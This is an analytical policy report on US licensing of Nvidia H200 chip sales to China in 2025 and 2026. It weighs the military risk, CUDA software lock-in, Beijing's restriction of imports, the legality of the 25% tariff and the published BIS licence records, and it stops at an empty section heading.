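Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said China's military "simply can't rely" on American chips, because of the security risk, and doesn't need them. John Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically ran on 100,000 chips or more, far more than China's military had asked for. He said China had enough of its own chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare", and that it would be as "nonsensical" for its military to depend on American technology as for the US military to depend on Chinese technology.

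Some evidence supports Nvidia's position. McFaul and Bresnick found that many PLA requests required domestic technology, and the military also buys systems with Huawei chips. But such requirements do not always keep American chips out. WireScreen found that military units often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, so that the purchase looked domestic.

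Huang's point about security is strongest for weapons that have to work during a war, when the United States could cut off spare parts and software updates. It is weaker for research, because a laboratory that models radar signatures on a network with no outside connection takes much less risk and keeps its results even if the chips later fail. The PLA can therefore use American chips where they save time without relying on them.

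Rizzo's figure of 100,000 chips describes systems that develop and run leading AI models, but cracking passwords or simulating airflow takes far fewer. The largest contract WireScreen found, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 servers at the National University of Defense Technology. Even if each server held eight AI chips, the cluster would have only about 3,800. It would be of little use for building a model to rival America's best, but it could run existing models and many weapons simulations.

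The critics' case is also weaker because most military jobs need few chips. A laboratory that needs 16 chips can probably get them from a smuggler or a rental company whether or not BIS licenses sales to Alibaba. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, identified 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Sellers had hidden the chips inside much larger contracts. Export controls are poorly suited to stopping such small purchases, though they can make each one slower and more expensive.

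Rizzo's claim that China has "millions to spare" is doubtful, given Epoch's estimate that Huawei would make only about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. The military could still meet its known needs from a small part of Huawei's output if the government gave it priority.

H200 sales could leave more Huawei chips for the military, because a company that buys H200s needs fewer of them. The rule's ban on military use doesn't prevent this. FDD, the think tank where Pottinger works, argued in July that even small sales would relieve pressure on leading Chinese companies tied to the defence industry. The effect is probably modest, because the PLA has asked for few chips and Beijing could easily give the military priority.

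### Is an H200 like a submarine or a fighter?

Besides submarine propulsion and the F-47 fighter, Pottinger compared the H200 decision with helping the PLA's biological warfare programme and showing Beijing how best to paralyse American power grids with cyberattacks. All four have a clear military purpose from the start, whereas H200 buyers have different purposes, and BIS can refuse a buyer it believes plans to use the chips for military ends.

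The comparison is weakest where it depends on secrecy. The United States guards the design of its submarine propulsion systems, and Chinese engineers could learn things from a single example that they would use in every later submarine. The H200, by contrast, is on general sale in the United States, and China already has the same processor in the H800s it bought lawfully. The New York Times notes that some military buyers may have wanted Nvidia chips to take them apart, but engineers who did so would still lack the factories to make them. The military value of an H200 lies mostly in the calculations it performs, so the gain to China grows with the number sold and shrinks as better chips appear.

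Pottinger's comparison is more convincing about what happens after the chips are delivered. The United States cannot take back an H200, and a military unit can use one without modifying it. The cyber unit that wanted A100 servers to crack passwords asked for the same hardware a business would buy. A chip is therefore not safe to export just because it is widely available in America.

A precision machine tool is a better comparison for the H200 than a submarine. It can make parts for cars or missiles, so a government deciding whether to export one has to consider who is buying, how many they want and whether anyone can check how the tools are used. The critics' best objection to the H200 sales is that BIS will often be unable to check how buyers use the chips.

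## Would sales keep China dependent on American chips?

The administration and Nvidia argued that H200 sales were safe and would also help America stay ahead. They said the sales would do this because Chinese developers would keep using Nvidia's software, Huawei would lose customers, and Nvidia would earn money for research. Critics replied that Beijing would take the chips and build its own chip industry anyway. Beijing ended up keeping most of the chips out of China.

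### The case for selling

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, first made the argument about the H20. *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reports that in July 2025 he called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and opposed selling China the latest ones, but wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC the same month that the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Pottinger later attacked the word "addicted".

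Sacks used the same reasoning for the H200, which he called a "lagging" chip. According to TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*, the administration justified the sales partly on the grounds that the H200 was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest chips. For the plan to work, the chip had to be good enough for Chinese companies to prefer it to Huawei's, but old enough to keep them behind their American rivals.

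If Alibaba and ByteDance buy Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's, Huawei would lose their help in improving its chips as well as the revenue. Customers find a chip's faults, ask for missing features and write software that later customers can use. Without that help, Huawei's next chip will probably be worse than it would have been, which would give both companies another reason to stay with Nvidia.

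Estimates of the money at stake vary widely. Huang put China's market at $50 billion a year, while Bloomberg's analysts expected about $10 billion a year from H200s. By May 2026 analysts expected only $3.5 billion to $4 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. Nvidia could already sell nearly everything it could make, so research funding was the weakest part of the case for the sales.

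The best evidence that sales would keep China dependent is that Chinese companies went on choosing Nvidia until Washington began restricting its chips in 2022, even though Beijing had subsidised chipmaking since 2014. Huang says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from about 95% to zero. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues that the United States is building the rival it fears by pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers (Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*).

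### How software lock-in works

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips. It includes a programming language, tools that translate programs into instructions for the chip, and large libraries of ready-made code. It makes switching to another company's chips expensive in several steps:

1. A developer describes a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which has commands for common operations such as multiplying two grids of numbers. This code mostly does not depend on the chip.
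2. The framework hands each operation to a kernel, a small program written for a particular kind of chip. For Nvidia's chips, many of these kernels come from libraries that Nvidia has been improving for nearly two decades.
3. A company that trains large models often finds the standard kernels too slow for its design. Its engineers write their own in CUDA and tune them to the chip's memory and to the links between chips.
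4. Huawei's chips can't run those kernels. To switch, the company has to rewrite them for CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, and then check that the model still trains properly, because small differences in rounding can spoil a long run.
5. Developers who stay with CUDA publish more code for it and train more people to use it, so the next company has even more reason to choose Nvidia.

The cost of switching from Nvidia's chips matters much less to a big company. Suppose the switch takes 100 engineers one year, at $200,000 each, for a total of $20 million. That is $200 a chip for a company with 100,000 chips, but $20,000 a chip for a company with 1,000, not far below the $27,000 that Chinese buyers would reportedly pay for an H200. The US government licensed sales to about ten large firms, the ones that could most easily afford to switch. But even a company that can afford to switch may fail,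 as DeepSeek did when it tried to train R2 on Huawei's chips.

Lock-in is also weaker for inference than for training. Any suitable chip can load a finished model, and running it takes fewer specialised kernels than training it. A company can therefore train a model on Nvidia's chips and serve it to customers on Huawei's.

Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees in September 2026 that the company's goal in computing was to become Nvidia, and that rapid change in AI might weaken Nvidia's advantages, such as CUDA (Zhou (2026), in *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia*). Guo has an interest in saying so, but his claim about CUDA is plausible because AI models can now do much of the work of translating code from one system to another.

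### The critics' answer

Pottinger told the House committee that Beijing saw Nvidia's chips as a stopgap until Chinese chipmakers could "catch up, overtake and eliminate Nvidia". He relied mainly on a statement by Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who had said that China's determination to innovate independently would be "unwavering" even if it imported Nvidia chips. Pottinger treated Wei's view as authoritative because the association's charter commits it to uphold Marxism-Leninism and Xi Jinping Thought. The charter is weak evidence that Wei was speaking for the government. But Xi himself had called in October 2025 for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors, which supports Pottinger's account of Beijing's aims.

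Pottinger's spending figures need some correction. He said Beijing had "set aside" nearly $70 billion for its chip industry in December 2025, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. According to TTNews, Bloomberg had reported that month only that China was considering incentives worth up to $70 billion. Pottinger also said China had already spent at least four times what Congress appropriated for chips in the 2022 CHIPS Act. The act provided about $52.7 billion, so China's estimated $145 billion is about 2.8 times as much. The ratio reaches four only if the $70 billion that Beijing was still considering is included.

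Even the lower figure supports his main point, because China's spending is still very large and began long before the United States restricted AI chips. Finer traced the policy to Made in China 2025, a plan to make China less dependent on the rest of the world and the rest of the world more dependent on China. He told the committee he knew of no evidence that China would slow its push to make its own chips, even as it acquired American ones.

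Chinese state media had been arguing about the same question. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate between those who wanted H200s because China was short of computing power and those who thought the risks were too great. The sceptics worried that Washington could cut off supplies, that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers, and that American chips might contain hidden means of surveillance or shutdown. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had also carried a warning in July 2025 that Nvidia used CUDA to lock in its customers.

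These articles support the critics' account of what Beijing wants. They also suggest that Sacks was right about what the sales might do, since Chinese commentators feared the effects he hoped for. Pottinger and Finer showed that Beijing would keep paying for its own chips, but not that Chinese chipmakers would improve as quickly if their best customers bought from Nvidia.

In the short run, though, H200 sales could not have taken much business from Huawei, which could probably sell every chip it made while the memory shortage limited its output. Competition from Nvidia would hurt Huawei more once its supply caught up with demand.

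The United States had also weakened its own case by abruptly halting H20 sales in April 2025, which left Chinese companies that had built systems around the chip exposed. That December, a commentary in *Economic Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, argued that temporarily loosening export controls could not repair the trust that Washington's policy changes had destroyed. Chinese companies have less reason to commit to a supplier that may be cut off, however good its software is.

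### What Beijing did with the H200

Sacks, the leading advocate of the plan to take market share from Huawei, was among the first to doubt that it would work. On 12 December 2025, four days after Trump announced the sales, Sacks said that China was "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). He thought the Chinese government had "figured out" the plan. Sacks was relying on a news article that he did not identify, and Beijing had not announced a decision. The administration still published its rule a month later.

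Beijing reportedly told technology companies in early January to pause their H200 orders (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*). On 13 January, the day BIS announced its rule, officials summoned companies and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. The same week, customs authorities told agents that the H200 could not enter the country. One person briefed on the matter called this "basically a ban for now" (The Standard, *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*). Officials reportedly allowed some exceptions, such as for research with universities (HotHardware, *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports*).

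The ban soon looked less absolute. Wang and Delach report that early in 2026 the Chinese government authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and considered making companies buy a quota of Chinese chips with each order. The authorisation did not lead to deliveries at the time. Washington caused part of the delay, because the State Department was pressing for tighter terms in early February and Nvidia was still disputing the customer screening rules.

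By May the United States had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, and the main obstacle to sales was the Chinese government. Lutnick had said in April that China was blocking imports to steer investment towards its own chipmakers. Companies that had placed orders earlier in the year told Nvidia they could not complete them. After meeting Xi in Beijing in May, Trump told reporters that China "chose not to" approve purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

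In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s if they explained why Chinese chips wouldn't suffice. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that analysts saw this as a way to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while Chinese chipmakers caught up. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the total might be under 200,000 and that Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference. A week later, the head of BIS still called deliveries "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

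The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer, and by 19 August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve every purchase. Regulators wanted companies to keep most of their allowance off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many chips.

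About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, AsiaOne reports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had entered through intermediaries, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The table compares these numbers with Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, equivalent to about 880,000 H200s.

| | H200s | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
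|---|---|---|
| Authorised for three companies in early 2026 | 400,000 | 45% |
| Possible total under the July plan | under 200,000 | under 23% |
| Received by each of several companies by November | about 10,000 | 1% |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | about 600,000 | 68% |

### What the refusal means for each side

Beijing's decision not to let Chinese companies import H200s undermines the hope that sales would make China dependent on American chips, because companies could hardly grow more dependent on chips they were not allowed to import. Sacks's plan required the Chinese government either not to notice its purpose or not to mind it, but the government noticed and minded.

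Beijing's refusal of H200 imports also gives supporters of the sales one good argument. Beijing probably believed that the chips would hurt Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, since it would have had little reason to refuse them if it expected them only to speed up China's AI industry. But its motives weren't entirely clear. It may also have wanted a stronger position in talks with Washington, or have worried about security, as it had with the H20.

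The refusal greatly reduced the harm the critics had predicted. If five companies had each received 10,000 chips, the total would have been 50,000, about 6% of Huawei's output for the year. Pottinger had warned that the sales would help China surpass the United States in AI, but that many chips could not do so.

Beijing did use the chips it let in much as Pottinger and Finer had expected. It meant them for training, where Chinese chips are weakest and CUDA matters most, and kept inference for Chinese suppliers as far as it could, so Huawei kept most of its market. Each imported H200 therefore helps China more, and Sacks's plan less, than it would in an open market. Beijing could also easily reverse its refusal. If it released the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, China would quickly gain about two thirds as much computing power as Huawei was expected to add in all of 2026.

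Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than $100,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that export rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne. All the H200s that the American cap allowed would have cost about $24 billion. Like the H200, the graphics cards run CUDA, but the orders do not show that Beijing will admit them.

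Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips that reached the country illegally. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that China has restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, enough for roughly 1.2 million H200s. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China, because many servers travel through other countries. Some are ordinary servers that need no licence, but those arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips.

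Many Chinese developers would probably have stayed on CUDA in 2026 whether or not Washington approved the H200, which weakens the case that the sales were necessary to keep them there. It also means that the "zero" market share Huang cited for Nvidia describes the company's authorised business much better than it describes what Chinese developers use.

Even if China stayed dependent on American chips, this would give Washington only limited power. To use it, the United States would have to threaten to stop supplies, and each threat would give Chinese companies another reason to switch. The H20 ban had already had some of that effect.

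### Huang's case in December 2026

Huang repeated the argument on 1 December 2026 in a closed interview with the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on China. In his prepared remarks, he warned that restrictions on American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to build scale, technology and standards. He compared this with 5G mobile networks, where he said America had mistakenly ceded leadership to China, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

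The comparison with 5G would fit better if Huawei had solved its memory shortage. Huawei could supply 5G equipment to much of the world, but it can't yet make enough AI chips for China. By 2026, Beijing itself was also protecting Huawei's market. Nvidia said in a regulatory filing that Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling all the H200s its American licences covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge related to the chip in the first half of its financial year.

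Huang's statement to the Senate Banking Committee two days later was more general and did not mention Huawei or the H200. He said America was best served when the world's AI infrastructure ran on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also said that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

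Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, had taken the opposite position in July, saying the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Both men have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia wants Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

Huang also said in the House interview that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). This goes well beyond the administration's policy of selling only older chips, but it follows from the argument that sales keep China dependent. Huawei's chips will improve, so Nvidia can keep Chinese customers buying H200s for only a few years before it has to offer them better chips. Selling Blackwells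 would also give China much more computing power per chip, and Huang's Senate statement gives no reason to think Beijing would let more of them in.

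## Should security controls be traded for money or concessions?

The administration takes 25% of the chips' value in return for approving H200 sales. In 2025 it asked for 15% of the revenue from the weaker H20, and it has also eased some export controls during trade talks with China. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, objected to both practices in his reaction to the H20 deal: "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either" (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

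The two complaints need separate answers because a government can charge for licences without trading controls for Chinese concessions, and vice versa.

### Taking a share of the money

The objection to payment is a dilemma:

1. Selling H200s to China is either dangerous or safe.
2. If it is dangerous, a payment to the US government does not make it less so.
3. If it is safe, the government has no security reason to restrict it, and so nothing to charge for.
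4. Either way, the payment should play no part in the decision.

The first premise is the weak one, because risk comes in degrees. A government that thinks a sale carries a small risk might reasonably want something in return, just as it might tax a polluting factory instead of closing it. But that works only if the money is large compared with the harm or the government spends it on reducing the harm. At $27,000 each, 880,000 H200s (about as many as the January cap allows) would bring the government about $5.9 billion, less than a tenth of 1% of annual federal spending. Little of it is likely to reach the people who enforce the rules. Mayer Brown notes that the 2026 budget gives BIS at least $10 million to enforce restrictions on advanced chips. The government would collect $10 million from the sale of about 1,500 H200s.

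The public also has a claim to some of the profit, because the government creates much of a licence's value by restricting who can sell. Governments auction radio frequencies for the same reason. Jensen Huang told House investigators on 1 December 2026 that the chance to compete in China was "a big gift for us". The public's claim is a good argument for charging for sales the government would approve anyway, but it doesn't help decide which sales to approve.

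Huang also said that Trump asked for 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump settled on 25%. By this account, they were negotiating over revenue, and the rate was unrelated to the risk. Huang added that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same share of Blackwell sales. Better chips cost more, so the government would earn the most per chip from the sales that critics fear most. At the $40,000 price Epoch AI assumes for a Blackwell B300, the government's share would be $10,000 a chip, compared with $6,750 for an H200.

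This incentive, which Amo and Meeks warned about in January, is a more serious problem than the dilemma. Trump has since said publicly that he has considered having the government take a stake in Nvidia, which would give it an interest in all the company's sales. *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony* (Palmer, 2026) reports that he also owns up to $62 million in Nvidia stock. None of this proves that money decided the H200 case. BIS says it has refused some orders, though the government loses revenue each time it does.

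Republicans have mostly applied the principle to companies. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said on 3 December that it was "deeply disturbing" when anyone put profit ahead of national security, but his opening statement did not mention the government's own share. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, included Huang's "friends in the Trump administration" among those who stood to make money (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

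### Using controls in trade talks

Finer wanted export controls, like policy on Taiwan, kept out of trade talks. He did not spell out every step of his argument, but it depends on roughly three premises. The first is that chip controls protect an advantage that better trade terms could not replace. The second is that if Washington relaxes a control for the sake of trade, Beijing will learn that pressure works and apply more. The third is that allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies give up sales to support the controls, will then have less reason to keep supporting them.

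Events in 2025 give this some support. Fortune (2025) reports that Washington signalled it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade-war truce, and BIS reportedly held back new controls on China during tariff talks. According to the Congressional Research Service, after BIS approved the H20, China accused Nvidia of breaking antitrust terms from 2020 and reportedly pressed Washington to relax its limits on high-bandwidth memory, the component that most restricts Huawei's output. China might have pressed for this anyway, but the H20 approval evidently did not satisfy it.

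Those who see controls as legitimate leverage can point to a different bargain in July 2025, when BIS dropped its licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies. Missiles and fighter jets use these magnets, as do cars, so refusing to negotiate would also have harmed security. BIS had introduced the software requirements earlier that year, so the United States was not giving up a long-standing control.

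How negotiable a control should be depends on its purpose. Some sanctions are meant to change a government's behaviour, and they work only if the country that imposes them is willing to lift them. The chip controls are meant to deny China a capability, and lifting them defeats that purpose unless China offers something worth at least as much to American security. Finer's rule is too strict for controls that Washington adopts as leverage but persuasive for the controls on advanced chips.

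The H200 is a weaker example of such bargaining than the H20. Trump announced no Chinese concession in return for the H200, despite Meeks's complaint about bargaining chips, and the 25% comes from companies that import the chips. If the approval was meant as a concession to China, Washington appears to have got little for it, and Beijing might not have offered much, since it then kept most of the chips out.

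### The 15% share of H20 sales

The 15% condition on H20 licences, which Fortune (2025) called unprecedented, also applied to a similar AMD chip, the MI308. In late August 2025 Nvidia told investors that officials expected the 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it, and that any request for a share of revenue could lead to litigation. Nvidia was probably warning investors that someone might sue the company, although investingLive's *Nvidia (NVDA) threatens litigation if US government seeks to take a percentage* (2025) took the statement as a threat to sue the government.

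The Congressional Research Service raised two legal obstacles to the arrangement. ECRA bars BIS from collecting a fee for considering or issuing an export licence. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State."

The constitutional ban on export taxes does not cover user fees, which pay for a government service, but the Supreme Court has read this exception narrowly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it barred the government from charging exporters a harbour tax of 0.125% of the value of their cargo, because cargo value is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a harbour. A 15% share of revenue seems even less closely tied to the cost of processing a licence.

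The administration's lawyers could call the payment voluntary because Nvidia agreed to it, though a company that cannot get a licence without paying has little choice. They could also argue that the Constitution's ban on taxing exports from "any State" does not cover an H20 shipped straight from Taiwan to China. That argument might succeed, but ECRA's ban on fees would still apply, because it covers the licence regardless of where the chip is shipped from.

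### The 25% tariff on the H200

For the H200 the administration used an import tariff instead. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) calls the 25% a surcharge, and Cameron calls it a licensing fee. The name matters because ECRA forbids licensing fees. Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January, hours after the House hearing, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

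The tariff depends on the BIS rule, which requires Nvidia to bring China-bound chips to the United States for testing. Customs charges 25% of their value on arrival, or $67.5 million on 10,000 chips valued at $27,000 each. Nvidia then exports them under its licence and pays nothing more.

Sri (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s China Shipments Hit New Hurdle As US Imposes Security Review* that this routing helps the government take its share without breaking the ban on export taxes. In March, officials were reportedly still considering legal structures that would not look like such a tax.

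Mayer Brown's summary of the tariff lists exemptions for large American data centres, research and development, start-ups, the public sector and several other domestic uses. An H200 imported for a large data centre in Texas is therefore exempt, while an identical chip bound for Shanghai is subject to a 25% tariff. The tariff also applies to chips that pass through the United States on their way to allied countries.

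| | H20 (August 2025) | H200 (from January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 15% | 25% |
| Charged on | Revenue from licensed sales | Value of the chips on import |
| Legal form | Condition of the licence; no published regulation as of late August 2025 | Import tariff under Section 232 |
| Main legal weakness | ECRA's ban on licence fees | May be an export tax in disguise |

The tariff avoids both obstacles in form, because it taxes imports and customs collects it separately from any licence application. In effect, it is close to an export tax, because most American users are exempt and BIS's rule routes the China-bound chips through the United States. The chips are sent there for laboratory testing, but a laboratory in Taiwan could measure their speed just as well. The detour also means that the administration can't reuse one of its possible defences of the H20 deal, since an H200 that leaves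 from an American airport is clearly an export from a State. A court would have to decide whether to judge the tariff by its form or by its effect.

The use of Section 232 is also questionable, because it is hard to see how an H200 that enters the country only for testing threatens national security as an import. Courts, however, have generally given presidents wide discretion under this law. ABC News' *Trump administration races to rebuild US tariff wall* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court has struck down Trump's tariffs on imports from almost every country. Those tariffs rested on an emergency powers law, so the ruling does not settle whether the chip tariff is legal.

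Customs collects the tariff when chips enter the United States, so the US government gets the money whether or not Beijing lets the chips into China. If all of the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November had come through the United States at $27,000 each, the tariff would have been about $4 billion.

### Meeks's account of Nvidia's legal advice

House investigators interviewed Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, behind closed doors on 2 December 2026. Meeks said afterwards that Teter had considered the government's share of H20 sales illegal (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal*, 2026). By Meeks's account, Teter warned the company that handing its profits directly to the government had no legal or constitutional basis, and the administration then devised the 25% tariff (The Intellectualist, *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals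 Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*, 2026). Meeks told the television channel MS NOW that Trump had found "a way to get around the Constitution".

Meeks is a leading critic of the sales and was describing someone else's testimony, but his account of the H20 arrangement fits the warning that Nvidia gave investors in August 2025. His account is much weaker evidence against the H200 tariff. If the H20 arrangement was illegal, replacing it with a legal one was the right thing to do, and Meeks would still have to show that the tariff is really an export tax. Palmer reports that Meeks described the H200 arrangement on television as paying for a licence. Such a payment would probably break ECRA, but the proclamation imposes a tariff.

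Huang, whom the committees had interviewed the day before, treated the 25% as a commercial term. Cameron reports that he said Nvidia would have preferred a lower percentage but appreciated the chance to sell in China.

No court appears to have ruled on either arrangement. The companies that pay have the clearest right to sue, but Nvidia and AMD want the licences and could lose them if they won. Members of Congress usually can't sue just because they think a president has broken the law, but they can investigate. In November the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees, which handle taxes and tariffs, opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

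## Licences, deliveries and investigations in 2026

BIS licensed far more chips for China in 2026 than Nvidia delivered. That autumn, much of the argument came from people comparing figures for different stages of a sale.

| Stage | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that exporters applied to sell | 3,444,160 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Chips that BIS licensed | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
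| H200s that Nvidia sold to Chinese customers | roughly 90,000 to 125,000 | up to 25 October 2026 |
| Nvidia's revenue from these sales | $2.4 billion | the quarter ending 25 October 2026 |

The first two rows also include AMD's MI325X. The third is an estimate based on Nvidia's revenue, explained below.

### The first licences

On 25 February Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers. Nvidia had not earned any revenue from them and did not know whether Beijing would allow the chips into China.

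In May, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but that none had received any. By July the department had also cleared a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other firms, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". Quaggin reports that Kessler called this "the bottom line" for the American people. Exports were minimal, but mainly because Beijing was limiting imports. They are little evidence of how careful BIS had been, because BIS decides how many chips to license and had already licensed hundreds of thousands.

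At the same hearing Meeks complained that BIS had not added a Chinese company to its export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Kessler answered that it was important to enforce the existing list. Reuters had reported in June that the Commerce Department was holding off on adding DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because the administration wanted to avoid tension with Beijing.

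The January rule bars companies on the Entity List from any licensed H200 sale. This bar does not cover a company that officials have flagged but not listed, so BIS must use its own judgement in each case to refuse it a licence.

### The licence records

Kessler told the July hearing that he had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications. On 19 November Mast published licensing records under an ECRA provision that allows disclosure when secrecy would harm the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history.

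The main record is a BIS summary dated 11 May. The approvals came from 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), and the approval rate by number of chips was

879,868 ÷ 3,444,160 ≈ 26%.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, said that BIS had approved about one chip in four and did not seem to be approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

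The rate is weak evidence of restraint, because exporters had asked for far more chips than the rule allowed. Outside estimates of the cap on H200s ranged from about 790,000 to a million, so BIS had licensed roughly as many chips as the cap seemed to permit, although some of the 879,868 were MI325Xs, which have a separate allowance. BIS could have reached the same rate by cutting requests to fit the limit, without finding fault with any buyer. It also may not have refused all of the other 2.56 million chips, since some applications may still have been pending in May.

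The figures for individual buyers also suggest that BIS was applying numerical limits. On 19 December 2025, more than three weeks before the rule came out, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent. BIS licensed 75,000 for Alibaba, the limit per company that officials had discussed, and twice that number, 150,000, for Tencent and its subsidiaries.

Nvidia described the approvals as "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes" and said the process had taken more than half a year. A BIS spokesperson said several government agencies took part in the decisions. Meeks said BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny".

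According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low", which supports Meeks. The exporters wrote those applications and wanted the sales, so the ratings do not show what BIS concluded. But because the ratings are all the same, they cannot help BIS decide which sales to examine more closely.

### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

The committee highlighted four buyers that, when it published the records, were on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. They accounted for 272,000 of the 879,868 licensed chips, or about 31%. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the figure for each company.

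| Buyer | Chips licensed | Share of all licensed chips | On the list by 11 May? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17.0% | Yes |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% | No, added in June |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% | No, added in June |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% | No, added in June |
| Total | 272,000 | 30.9% | |

McGuire called it "astonishing" that Chinese military companies had received more than 30% of the AI chips sent to China. He said it raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed national security before approving the licences. His figure is correct for the chips licensed, but the records mark those chips "Approved, not shipped". When BIS approved the sales, only Tencent was listed as a Chinese military company, so the share licensed to listed companies was 17%.

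The timing does not fully rebut McGuire's argument. The Defense Department takes part in licence reviews, and it added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list within weeks of the BIS summary, so its officials were probably preparing those additions while BIS was considering the licences. They may have objected and been overruled, or they may have seen no conflict, since the list does not bar a company from buying chips. The published figures do not show which happened.

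The other 69% of the licensed chips, about 608,000, went to buyers that received less attention. A company that is not on the Pentagon's list may still have military customers, so the 31% share that went to listed companies is an imperfect measure of the military risk.

### Maginfra and New Matrix

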